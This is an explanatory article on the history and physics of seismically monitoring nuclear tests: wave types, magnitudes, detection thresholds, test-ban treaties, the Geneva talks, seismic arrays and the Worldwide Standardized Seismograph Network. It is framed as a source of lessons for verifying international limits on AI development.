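# Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, and what AI monitoring could copy from it

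## What does a seismograph record, and which test bans relied on it?

Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests uses earthquake-recording instruments to find underground nuclear explosions, tell them apart from earthquakes and estimate their size. States and university scientists have practised it since the late 1950s, often against the wishes of the government doing the testing. The National Academies' *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research*, an American survey from the 1990s, counted 514 nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space by then, and more than 1,570 underground. Underground tests are harder to monitor than the others. Satellites can detect the flash of an explosion in the air, and sea water carries sound so well that hydrophones pick up an underwater blast across an ocean. Rock blocks the light and usually holds back most of the radioactive debris, but it transmits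 the shaking.

The history of test-ban monitoring interests people who design checks on AI development because hostile powers spent a long time verifying each other's compliance. Governments that wanted to limit the training of AI models would also have to rely on promises from rivals they did not trust.

### From the explosion to the record

A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a microsecond. The rock next to it turns to gas at about a million degrees and several million atmospheres of pressure, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). A shock wave spreads outward, melting and crushing the nearby rock, and weakens as it travels. Beyond a distance that seismologists call the elastic radius, it is too weak to break the rock, which oscillates a few times and returns to its original state. Those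 oscillations travel on through the Earth as seismic waves, which carry a small fraction of the explosion's energy. For a given yield (the explosion's energy in tons or kilotons (kt) of TNT equivalent), the strength of the waves depends on the rock around the device.

The P ("primary") wave reaches a distant station first. It moves rock back and forth along its line of travel, as a sound wave moves air, and it passes through both solids and liquids. In typical crustal rock it travels at about 6 km per second. The S ("secondary") wave travels at about 3.5 km per second and shakes the rock at right angles to its line of travel, like a ripple along a rope. It cannot pass through liquids, because they do not resist shearing. An explosion pushes outward equally on all sides, which produces mostly P waves, although uneven rock and old stresses in the crust add some S waves. An earthquake, in which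 two blocks of crust slip past each other, produces mostly S waves. Many methods for telling explosions from earthquakes are based on this difference.

P and S waves travel through the body of the Earth. Surface waves travel along the top, more slowly, at around 3 km per second. The Rayleigh wave, the surface wave that matters most in test monitoring, rolls the ground somewhat as a swell rolls water, and the motion fades with depth. Surface waves arrive last and are usually the largest signal on the record of a distant shallow earthquake. Their wavelengths run to tens of kilometres, so small irregularities in the rock disturb them less than they disturb P waves. This made surface waves attractive for measuring Soviet tests.

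The Lg wave consists of shear energy that leaves the source at a shallow angle and meets the base of the continental crust too obliquely to pass into the mantle. It travels along the crust by reflecting up and down repeatedly, much as light does inside a glass fibre. Under an ocean, where the crust is far thinner, it fades out within a short distance. On land it is typically the largest wave on a record made within 2,000 km of the source, and where the crust transmits well, the Lg wave of a large explosion can travel several thousand kilometres.

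That figure of 2,000 km is the usual boundary between regional distance (closer) and teleseismic distance (farther), and it mattered politically because a government can record teleseismic waves on its own soil or an ally's. Teleseismic P waves travel deep in the mantle, where the rock is fairly uniform, and they are simple to interpret between about 3,300 and 9,000 km from the source. Regional waves are stronger, and for a very small explosion they may be the only ones detectable above the noise. But they travel through the crust, which differs a great deal from place to place, so analysts have to study each region before they can interpret its records. Recording regional waves also requires a nearby station, which for a country the size of the Soviet Union generally meant one inside it. The West had no such stations available for decades after 1963, so it relied on teleseismic signals for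 monitoring.

A seismometer contains a heavy mass hung on a spring inside a frame fixed to the ground. When a wave passes, the frame moves, but the mass tends to stay still because of its inertia. The seismometer measures the difference and magnifies it electronically, and the plot of that motion against time is called a seismogram. Most stations measure motion in three directions (north to south, east to west and vertical) so that seismologists can reconstruct the full movement of the ground. A modern instrument can register a displacement of a ten-billionth of a metre, about the spacing of atoms, so background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic limits what a station can record. Engineers reduce the noise by lowering seismometers into boreholes about 100 m deep, or by building a seismic array, a group of instruments spread over an area. Adding an array's records together, with small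 time shifts to line up a wave from one direction, strengthens the signal and partly cancels the noise. The shifts that work best also show the direction the wave came from.

### Magnitude

A magnitude expresses the size of a wave after a correction for the distance it has travelled. For the P wave, the standard recipe is

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

where A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is the period of the wave and Q is a correction, taken from tables, for the distance and depth of the source. The result is the body-wave magnitude, mb. Surface waves yield a second magnitude, Ms, by a similar recipe, and Lg a third. One event can therefore have several magnitudes that disagree, and the disagreement is itself informative.

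The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold change in amplitude. Suppose that a 1 kt explosion in solid rock registers as magnitude 4.3 in some region. If the tester sets off the same device in a cavity large enough to muffle it fully, a technique called decoupling, the waves can shrink by a factor of about 70. The logarithm of 70 is a little over 1.8, so the event would then register at about 2.5. The National Academies use these numbers to show how small an event a network must be able to detect if its operators want to account for decoupling.

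A magnitude measures only ground motion. Converting it to kilotons requires a formula that differs from one test site to another.

### Four tasks with different limits

A monitoring network detects a signal, locates the source, identifies what the source was and, if it was an explosion, measures the yield. Newspaper accounts tend to conflate these four tasks. A network can detect a signal but fail to identify its source, and much of the argument over test bans has been about this problem.

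To detect a signal above the background noise, a computer compares the average strength of the recording over a short recent window with its average over a longer one, and flags a detection when the ratio passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches weaker events but produces more false alarms. On 11 July 1985, an array in Norway recorded a 0.25 kt Soviet test near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times the noise level. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a network entirely outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions below 1 kt anywhere in the country, provided the testers did nothing to muffle them.

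Seismologists can estimate how far away a source is because P waves travel faster than S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At the crustal speeds given above, each second of delay corresponds to about 8.4 km, so a 30-second gap puts the source roughly 250 km away. This gives the distance but not the direction. In a classroom exercise included in the seismologist Paul Richards's conference slides, one station's distance gives a circle of possible locations on the map, a second station's circle crosses the first at two points, and a third station's circle shows which point is right.

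In a real network, detections do not come labelled with their source, so a computer must first work out which arrivals at which stations belong to the same event. It then searches for the latitude, longitude, depth and time that best fit all the arrivals, using tables of how long each wave takes to cover each distance. For teleseismic P waves, those tables are accurate to about one second. Depth is hard to determine because a deeper source and a slightly different starting time affect arrival times at distant stations in almost the same way.

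Seismologists report the uncertainty as an ellipse that should contain the true location nine times out of ten. In 1995, while the monitoring system for the comprehensive ban was still a prototype with many stations missing, only 18 per cent of the events in its bulletin had an ellipse smaller than the treaty's goal of 1,000 square kilometres. The ellipse may also understate the error, because if the assumed wave speeds are wrong for a region, the data from all the stations can closely fit the wrong location.

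An event must also be larger to be located than to be detected. The same prototype published an event only if three or more of its primary stations had recorded P-type arrivals from it. In December 1995, just 5 per cent of detections at the primary stations were part of a published event. Most of the rest presumably came from small events that only one station had detected.

Identifying an event as a nuclear test is harder than detecting it. The Earth produces about 7,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4.0 or more, and about 209,000 of magnitude 2.5 or more, which is about 570 a day. Mines and quarries add small blasts of their own. Analysts can rule out most of these events by location alone, because nobody can place a bomb 30 km down. To identify the rest, they need several kinds of wave to be clear of the noise, so the identification threshold is always higher than the detection threshold.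 For the hypothetical network outside the Soviet Union, the Office of Technology Assessment put the identification threshold at about 1 kt, again assuming that nobody was trying to hide anything.

A large test is easy to record, but its yield may still be very uncertain, because the conversion from seismic magnitude to kilotons depends on local geology that the observer may never have examined. Observers can reduce this uncertainty by recording explosions of known yield at the same site to calibrate the conversion, while more sensitive instruments help little.

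### What each treaty required of seismologists

Verification matters in arms control because governments usually assume, as a precaution, that others would cheat if they felt sure of getting away with it. The Office of Technology Assessment added that whether a treaty is verifiable depends on judgments about how large a violation must be to matter and how much risk of missing one is tolerable. The three main test bans set different legal limits, so verifying each depended most on a different one of the four tasks.

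| Treaty | Dates | Terms | Work left to seismologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Signed August 1963, in force October 1963 | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water; underground tests stay legal | Following a rival's lawful underground programme |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed July 1974, in force 1990 | No underground weapon test above 150 kt | Measuring yields close to the limit |
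| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Opened for signature September 1996, not in force | No nuclear explosions anywhere | Detecting and identifying explosions of any size |

The 1963 treaty, which American documents often call the Limited Test Ban Treaty, set no limit on the size or number of underground tests, so seismologists had no such limit to verify. It still made seismology more important to the United States and the Soviet Union, because both now did all their testing underground and each wanted to know what the other was exploding.

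The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited weapons tests to 150 kt, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions of that size were easy to detect, and the US and Soviet governments had agreed to test weapons only at specified sites, so location was hardly in question either. Checking compliance therefore depended on measuring yield precisely enough to tell whether a given Soviet test had been 140 kt or 170 kt. A companion treaty of 1976 put the same limit on single explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. Both treaties stayed unratified for years, although both governments said they would keep to the limits in the meantime. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin institute SWP, attributes the delay to allegations of cheating and to mutual distrust.

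The CTBT replaced the yield limit with a ban on all nuclear explosions. It names no minimum yield, and the United States reads it as forbidding any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. A test's legality therefore depends on whether a nuclear explosion occurred, not on its exact yield. No seismic network can detect explosions all the way down to zero yield. SWP estimates that the treaty's own worldwide network, the International Monitoring System, reliably detects explosions above 500 to 1,000 tons. National networks and nearby stations can detect smaller ones in some places. Some banned explosions will always be too small to detect reliably, and governments have disagreed since before 1996 about whether tests that small would be worth the effort for a state.

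The treaty has wide support but is not yet in force. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) from the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing the treaty's verification. By then 188 states had signed. Both totals were the same on 24 September 2026, the thirtieth anniversary of the signing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty can enter into force only when all 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine have not, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026): China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in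 2023. Most states still act as though the ban applied. North Korea is the only state to have announced a nuclear test this century, most recently in September 2017.

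## How did states detect tests abroad without permission?

The United States began looking for foreign nuclear tests before any other country had carried one out. In 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the air force to develop a long-range detection system, and in August 1948 the Air Force created a secret office for the work, AFOAT-1. The historian William Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, writes that the office had an early success a year later, when air-sampling flights out of Alaska collected debris from the first Soviet bomb. The office later became the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which still runs the American network. The network now has more than 3,600 sensors, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Joint Geological and Geophysical Research Station*.

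Seismographs were one of AFOAT-1's four detection methods, alongside air sampling, microphones for very low-pitched sound and radio receivers. In early 1958 AFOAT-1 described the system in a secret report, which Lay circulated to the National Security Council (Lay, 1958, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). The system had eight seismic stations, in Spain, Turkey, Korea, Alaska, Australia and the mainland United States, and Britain ran a ninth. Each station had four concrete piers on solid rock, spaced where possible along a two-mile line, with a seismometer on every pier. Staff developed the film three times a day, read it by eye and sent anything suspicious to Washington by teletype. By its own account, AFOAT-1 could locate an explosion to within 2 to 5 miles but could estimate its yield only to the nearest factor of ten. An underground explosion of 10 kt would almost certainly have shown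 up on the film, but the analysts could not have proved that it was nuclear.

They had only one example to learn from, the Rainier test of 19 September 1957, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory fired a 1.7 kt device in a tunnel under a Nevada mesa. It was the first nuclear explosion to leave all its radioactive products underground. The laboratory tested underground because, the year before, testers had waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep the local fallout acceptable.

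The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the Rainier test no farther than 250 miles (400 km) away. Scientists who knew the data protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km based on a record from Alaska. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) notes that the Alaskan record for that day contains numerous other signals of about the same size, and that some ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves as large as Rainier's. Anyone who knew when the device had gone off could pick out its signal, but a monitor without that knowledge would first have had to match signals from several stations.

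### The Geneva experts

In the spring of 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised the National Security Council on whether the United States could police a test ban. The panel's answer, given in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, was a system of about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, backed by inspection teams and occasional overflights. Even with this system, about 300 underground disturbances a year equivalent to 1 kt or more would remain unexplained, including about 35 equivalent to 5 kt or more.

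Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then agreed to let scientists from both blocs study the problem together. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 "control posts" worldwide. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify nine-tenths of events equivalent to 1 kt or more.

The American figure was so high because of the one method the experts accepted for identifying explosions. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first movement of the P wave should be upward at every distant station, while an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some of them. The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement from each event. They also refused to rely on existing Soviet stations, because swapping a few wires inside a seismograph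 reverses the recorded motion and makes an explosion look like an earthquake.

William Penney, the head of the British delegation, came up with the compromise of aiming for 5 kt instead of 1 kt. The conference recommended 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships. The experts thought this network could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. Inspectors would have to deal with the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

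Between 15 and 20 of the posts would have been on Soviet soil, with at least 30 people at each. Herbert Scoville of the CIA regarded Soviet consent to this as a major concession. He also noted in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet delegates had pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as 1 kiloton. He reasoned that they would have welcomed the less sensitive one if they had been planning to cheat.

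The agreement on capability lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States fired a series of tests called Hardtack II, which included eight underground explosions, two of them large enough to give useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded from these that Rainier's magnitude was 4.06, not 4.25 as they had estimated. They also decided that the first movement had to be three times as large as the noise to be readable, rather than twice as large, as the experts had assumed. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reliably identify only events of about 20 kt or more.

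Carl Romney, a seismologist at AFOAT-1, then testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. The lower magnitude for Rainier explains little of this increase. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each unit down the magnitude scale, so a shift of 0.19 raises the count by only about half. The rest must have come from Romney's other assumptions, several of which were wrong. For example, he counted 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, nearly three times the modern figure. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s, seismologists had found the true number of indistinguishable earthquakes in the two countries to be approximately zero.

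Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss the new data because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer specified at Geneva. Later they made a better objection, pointing out that stations in the "shadow zone" had lowered the Americans' average magnitudes. In this zone, between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from a source, P waves are weaker because a layer of slower rock in the mantle spreads them out.

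### How many inspections?

The experts had left the politicians to decide who could order an inspection. Western governments wanted inspections to be automatic when technical criteria were met. Soviet officials saw each visit as an opportunity for spying and wanted the number of visits set by political agreement. Richards and Zavales describe how these positions changed.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
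|---|---|---|
| Summer 1958 | Inspect every suspicious unidentified event | Decide case by case, with a veto for each state |
| February–March 1960 | About 20 a year in the Soviet Union | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 a year in each of the three countries | 3 a year |
| August 1962 | A number below the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 to 3 a year |

The United States lowered the number of on-site inspections it wanted each year as the science improved. In 1962, new data cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40, of which perhaps 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The Soviet Union never offered more than three inspections a year, and its number had no such scientific basis.

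Better data did not always help the case for a ban. In 1960 Soviet negotiators proposed allowing an inspection only if stations could locate an event to within an area of 200 square kilometres. In December 1961 the United States exploded Gnome, a 3 kt device in a New Mexico salt bed, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. But the real site lay outside the 200 square kilometres around the calculated location. The calculated depth was 130 km, when the actual depth was about 350 m, and under the Soviet rules Gnome would have counted as an earthquake.

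The two governments also discussed sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed "black boxes", as a substitute for foreign staff. In January 1963 the Americans thought seven on Soviet territory might be enough, and the Soviet side offered three. By then the gap in both counts was small, but President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a comprehensive ban probably lacked the votes whatever number he agreed with Khrushchev.

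In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his demand that a moratorium on underground tests accompany a partial ban. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, went to Moscow with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban and settle for a partial one. The only seismologist with him, Frank Press, asked to meet Soviet colleagues and learned that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days the negotiators turned to the partial ban, which required no inspections because each side could already detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the governments could not agree on what to do about a few unidentified events a year. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network.

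### "National technical means"

In March 1962 Soviet diplomats argued that no treaty needed foreign inspectors, because each state could detect even underground tests by "national technical means", its own surveillance from outside the other's territory. Their government wanted to keep inspectors out. American officials did not accept the argument for underground tests. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) still used the phrase "unilateral detection systems" for this kind of surveillance.

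The 1963 treaty adopted the Soviet approach without naming it. It contains no verification clause, since both governments assumed that their own instruments would suffice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 put the phrase "national technical means" into law. Each party would use these means to verify compliance, and neither would interfere with the other's. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 repeated both provisions. The vague wording let each government accept the other's surveillance without describing its own.

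### Arrays

Western governments relied mainly on seismic arrays to extract more information from the weak signals that reached them from tests abroad. A short calculation gives the gain from adding an array's records together.

A P wave from a distant explosion rises steeply out of the mantle, so it sweeps across the surface faster than it moves through rock, at 20 km per second, say. If two seismometers stand 10 km apart along its path, the wave reaches the second one half a second after the first. For each direction and speed it tries, a computer works out the delay at every seismometer, shifts each record by that amount and adds them all together. If the choice matches the real wave, the signals line up, and N seismometers give a sum N times as large as one record. The noise differs from place to place, so peaks on one record partly cancel troughs on another, and the summed noise grows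 only by the square root of N:

gain in signal-to-noise ratio = N / √N = √N

Adding the recordings from 100 seismometers makes the signal 100 times larger but the noise only 10 times larger. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, so the seismometers can detect events one unit of magnitude smaller.

The formula explains why an American panel recommended in 1959, after Hardtack II, that each Geneva post have 100 seismometers instead of ten. This would have improved the ratio by a further factor of about three and made the first movement easier to read. Real arrays improve the ratio somewhat less than the formula predicts, because seismometers close together pick up some of the same noise, and those far apart sit on different rock, which alters the shape of the signal.

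Britain set up medium-sized arrays at home and in Canada, India and Australia. In 1965 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, built a much larger one in Montana, the Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA), with 525 sensors spread over an area 200 km across. LASA was part of Vela Uniform, ARPA's programme of research on detecting underground tests. By the square-root rule, its ideal gain is about 23. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that a few such arrays were expected to be able to monitor the whole globe.

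ARPA wanted the next array in Norway, where the geology is good for recording Soviet tests. The United States and Norway signed an agreement in June 1968, and Norwegian engineers finished the array, NORSAR, two years later. It had 132 short-period seismometers for P waves, in 22 clusters across 110 km, and each cluster also had a long-period instrument for surface waves. The builders needed agreements with 750 landowners. The United States paid 41 million kroner for construction and also supplied the equipment.

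Unlike AFTAC's stations, NORSAR operated under an agreement that let anyone share its data. The Norwegians put the data centre outside the fence of their defence research establishment to show that the data were open. In 1976 ARPA cut the array back because it now preferred a worldwide network of single stations. The Norwegian staff turned to much smaller arrays for regional waves. The first, NORESS, opened in 1985 and became the model for many others.

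### The Soviet stations

The Soviet Union also set up observatories specially to monitor nuclear explosions around the world, including four in Kazakhstan at Borovoye, Makanchi, Kurchatov and Aktyubinsk, according to Kazakhstan National Data Centre's *Observation network of the Institute of Geophysical Researches, ME RK*. All four stand on solid rock with little background vibration, deep inside a continent.

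Borovoye is the best documented station, because two American seismologists spent several days there in 1991. *Report of a visit to the Borovoye Geophysical Observatory* (Richards and Ekstrom, 1991) gives two accounts they heard of its origin. In one, a senior seismologist chose the site on expert advice. In the other, technicians recording Soviet tests in the region discovered by luck that they could also record American ones. Explosions in Nevada, about 10,000 km away, registered at Borovoye 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units above the international average, so the waves were two to two and a half times as large. Several people told the visitors that the station existed because of this sensitivity to Nevada tests.

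Borovoye began recording digitally in 1966 and kept data from virtually every underground test in Nevada from May 1967 on. Its staff timed the arriving seismic waves so closely that they came to believe the United States had published the wrong firing time for seven of 252 Nevada explosions. They put the errors at between a third of a second and a second.

In 1994 Kazakhstan's Institute of Geophysical Research took over the four observatories. AFTAC, once their American counterpart, has since helped build and operate three arrays in the country, including one at Makanchi.

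### What secrecy cost

For decades, secrecy kept both superpowers from making full use of what they knew. The Air Force did not admit until 1975 that AFTAC ran the detection system, and Soviet officials kept Borovoye's data from Western scientists until about 1989. Bethe's panel had pointed out in 1958 that a shared network would require the United States to reveal classified detection techniques.

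Many host countries knew what the American technicians were doing and had agreed to it, but Burr found a 1961 proposal to monitor French tests in Algeria from Libya without telling the Libyan government. It is unknown whether AFTAC carried out the proposal.

The bigger problem was persuading others. Romney, whose figures shaped the debate of 1959, was a senior scientist at an office that was then highly classified, as Patrick Space Force Base's *Vindication comes to scientist 60 years later* recounts. The Soviets had the same problem. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported that the waves were as strong as those of a 5 kt explosion under Rainier's conditions. This was a valuable clue that explosions in Central Asia produce much larger signals than equal ones in Nevada. It mattered for a proposal then under negotiation to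 ban all underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts thought that limit meant about 20 kt, but it corresponds to about 10 kt in Nevada and 2.5 kt at the main Soviet test site, so it would have restricted the Soviet Union far more.

Albert Latter, an American physicist who advised on the talks, rejected the Soviet report because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales calculate that both explosions would register at about magnitude 4.5, as the Soviet engineers had said.

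## Why did the United States fund an open world seismograph network?

In 1960 few outsiders could have checked either Romney's figures or the Soviet ones, because seismology was a small and poorly funded science. Richards and Zavales write that only a few tens of institutions in the world practised it, and other scientists rarely saw the paper records each one kept. Pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Many observatories did not know exactly how much their instruments magnified the ground's motion. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two most useful Hardtack II explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure a magnitude.

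By the end of 1967 the US government had paid for much of a worldwide network of about 120 seismograph stations, and anyone could buy copies of the records.

### The Berkner panel

In December 1958 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed the Panel on Seismic Improvement to look for ways to improve the Geneva network without adding manned posts. The physicist Lloyd Berkner led the panel, and its members included Bethe, Romney, Press and the statistician John Tukey. They met for two days in January 1959, considered thirteen ideas and judged four promising.

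The panel estimated that surface waves, which the Geneva experts had hardly used, could identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more. Seismometers in holes several thousand feet deep might make small signals ten times easier to detect. The panel also wanted 100 seismometers at each post, which it expected to improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. It also proposed placing automatic stations 170 km apart between the posts in earthquake regions, about 35 for every manned post. These could help identify events as small as 1 kt, but someone would have to visit each station every month or two, and the panel accepted that a host might occasionally tamper with one.

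The panel also thought governments had supported seismology less than many other sciences. The Geneva experts had recommended giving new instruments to the world's existing seismic stations, and the panel wanted this done within a year, "even if it must be done unilaterally by the U.S." In March it proposed equipping 100 to 200 stations. It outlined a budget of about $18 million a year for seismology, roughly 25 times the earlier level, plus $12 million a year for two years to fund research explosions.

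### Vela Uniform

The Pentagon started Vela Uniform in September 1959 as part of Vela, a wider ARPA programme that also covered explosions at high altitude and in space. Bates (1962), in *Detection and Identification of Nuclear Explosions Underground (Project VELA UNIFORM)*, described Vela Uniform as the first full national effort to develop a particular arms control technology. No single American university, company or laboratory had the breadth to do all the work, so ARPA divided it among about forty major contracts.

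Congress provided roughly what the panel had asked for. National Academies Press' *Research Support History* puts Vela's total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or about $20 million a year. Much of this was spent on building and running arrays such as LASA and NORSAR. Universities received around $6 million a year from ARPA until 1983. That was about a fifth of the agency's $31 million seismic research budget in 1970, and two-thirds of its $9 million budget in 1975. Even after adjusting for inflation, the universities' funding alone was several times what all of American seismology had received before 1960.

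The research explosions took longer to arrange. Soviet negotiators objected that the United States could use them to develop weapons, and the Pentagon did plan to attach weapons-effects experiments to some of the explosions. ARPA went ahead with chemical explosions but postponed the nuclear ones because the two governments could not agree on safeguards. The first nuclear test under Vela Uniform took place in October 1963, the month the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force.

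| Test | Date | Place | Yield | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoal | October 1963 | Sand Springs Range, Nevada | 12 kt | Compare an explosion with earthquakes from the same district |
| Salmon | October 1964 | Salt dome in Mississippi | 5.3 kt | Record an explosion in salt and leave a cavity |
| Long Shot | October 1965 | Amchitka Island, Alaska | 80 kt | Record and locate an explosion in an island chain with many earthquakes |
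| Sterling | December 1966 | The cavity left by Salmon | 0.38 kt | Measure how much a cavity muffles the signal |
| Scroll, Diamond Dust, Diamond Mine | 1968, 1970, 1971 | Nevada Test Site | Each under 20 kt | Provide further recordings from the main American test site |

Shoal dealt with a basic difficulty in comparing explosions with earthquakes. The record at any station depends on three things, which for each frequency of wave multiply together:

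record = source × path × instrument

If an explosion in Nevada and an earthquake in Japan look different on a record made in Norway, the cause may be the source, but it may also be the rock along two quite different paths. ARPA therefore fired Shoal in a part of Nevada that has frequent earthquakes of its own. When a station records both Shoal and a nearby earthquake, the path and the instrument are almost the same for each, so they cancel:

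explosion record / earthquake record = explosion source / earthquake source

Suppose the explosion and the earthquake produce equally large P waves at a station, but the earthquake's surface waves are six times larger. If the crust affected both events' waves alike, the difference must come from the sources. In practice the crust's effects do not cancel perfectly. The device also lay only a few hundred metres down, while most earthquakes start several kilometres deeper, and depth itself changes the strength of surface waves. Shoal was a single explosion in one type of rock, so seismologists needed comparable records of many events from many countries to find out whether the difference held elsewhere.

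### The standard stations

ARPA paid the US Coast and Geodetic Survey to build the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN). The Survey was a civilian agency that had run earthquake observatories for years. A National Research Council committee guided the design. Seismologists had run sets of stations with similar instruments since early in the twentieth century, as National Academies Press' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* recounts, but never with such uniform calibration.

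*The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a 1970s review from National Academies Press, describes the equipment. The committee chose proven instruments over new ones. Each station had three seismometers for short-period waves and three for long-period waves, with one in each set for each direction of motion. The gap between the two period ranges was deliberate, because natural background vibration is strongest at periods of about 3 to 9 seconds. Each station's crystal clock was accurate to one part in ten million, so it drifted by less than a hundredth of a second a day. The station fed a known electrical pulse into each instrument at the beginning and end of every record, so that a seismologist anywhere could use the pulse's shape on the paper to work out exactly how that instrument responded to each frequency.

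Station staff could set the magnification of the short-period instruments from 3,125 to 400,000, in steps that each doubled the last. If a station set to 50,000 draws a wave 10 mm high and one set to 12,500 draws it 5 mm high, dividing each height by the magnification gives ground motions of 0.2 and 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre, so the ground moved twice as far at the second station. The magnitude formula uses ground motion, not trace height. A factor-of-two error in ground motion changes the magnitude by 0.3, which at a typical test site would roughly double or halve the estimated yield.

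The survey opened the first station at Albuquerque, New Mexico, in October 1961 and added 89 more by the end of 1963. Most were outside the United States, in countries including India, Pakistan, Iran and Finland. The network had no stations in the Soviet bloc, China, France or French-speaking countries. China and France were developing their own nuclear weapons and wanted to keep the option of testing them. Canada stayed out because it had its own network. The Soviet Union built a separate system of 168 stations with its own standard seismograph.

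Host institutions ran the stations, developed the photographic records and lent them to an American data centre, which copied them onto film and sold copies at nominal cost to anyone who asked. A researcher could therefore study an earthquake or a nuclear test with records from a hundred stations without writing to each observatory.

### Earthquakes and plates

During the 1960s the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located grew three- to fivefold, and so did the precision of the locations. On a map the earthquakes fell into narrow, almost continuous belts around large quiet areas. According to the theory of plate tectonics, these belts mark the edges of the rigid, slowly moving plates that make up the Earth's outer shell.

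Seismologists also used the first movement of the P wave to study the earthquakes themselves. The pattern of upward and downward movements at different stations shows how the fault is oriented and which way it slipped. About 20 per cent of observations from the older stations contradicted the pattern, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those from WWSSN records.

The better data settled a dispute about the ridges that run along the ocean floor. Fractures cut these ridges into segments and offset them sideways. The first movements confirmed the hypothesis that new sea floor spreads outward from both segments, which makes the sides of the fracture between them slide in the opposite direction from the one the older view predicted. On the older view, each fracture had pulled apart a once continuous ridge and was still widening the offset.

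The National Academies panel that described these results had a reason to praise the network, because it was asking for more money for it. But the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who had no such interest, wrote in *The Politics of Seismology* (2003) that the network's significance for research "can hardly be overestimated".

### Policy or by-product?

Some of the evidence suggests that the United States made the network open deliberately, to attract hosts and train experts. The idea of re-equipping the world's stations came from an international conference. The survey placed most stations at institutions that were already interested in seismology or seemed likely to develop a research programme, although it chose some sites for their quiet rock or their location. By 1967 Vela Uniform had spent about $9 million on the network, American institutions had added more than $2.7 million, and foreign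 scientific organisations had contributed perhaps more than $6.5 million. The foreign organisations would hardly have paid so much towards a secret American monitoring network.

The purpose of the spending was still military. *Vela*, from ARPA's successor DARPA, describes the network as a way to detect underground tests. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, the network's designers tuned the instruments to pick up surface waves from very small events, so that analysts could tell smaller explosions from earthquakes. The Pentagon also gave up little by sharing the records. AFTAC's separate network remained secret, and the $9 million was less than a twentieth of what the Vela program spent on seismology before 1970.

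Most likely, seismologists designed the network to be open because they needed hosts for the stations and wanted the data, and the Pentagon paid for it because it needed better detection. There is little sign that ARPA wanted independent experts who could contradict it, and it reacted badly when some of them did in 1971.

In July 1970 ARPA held a conference at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, on telling explosions from earthquakes. The official who prepared the papers for publication favoured a test ban and added an optimistic summary. The following April the *Washington Post* reported that scientists could now identify even the smallest tests. ARPA's managers thought the summary reflected one man's views, so they tried to recall the copies and issued a more cautious version. Three seismologists at the University of California, San Diego, replied that the original better represented their opinion.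 Senator Case of New Jersey then accused the agency of suppressing data, and the story broke on the morning ARPA's director was due to address disarmament talks in Geneva.

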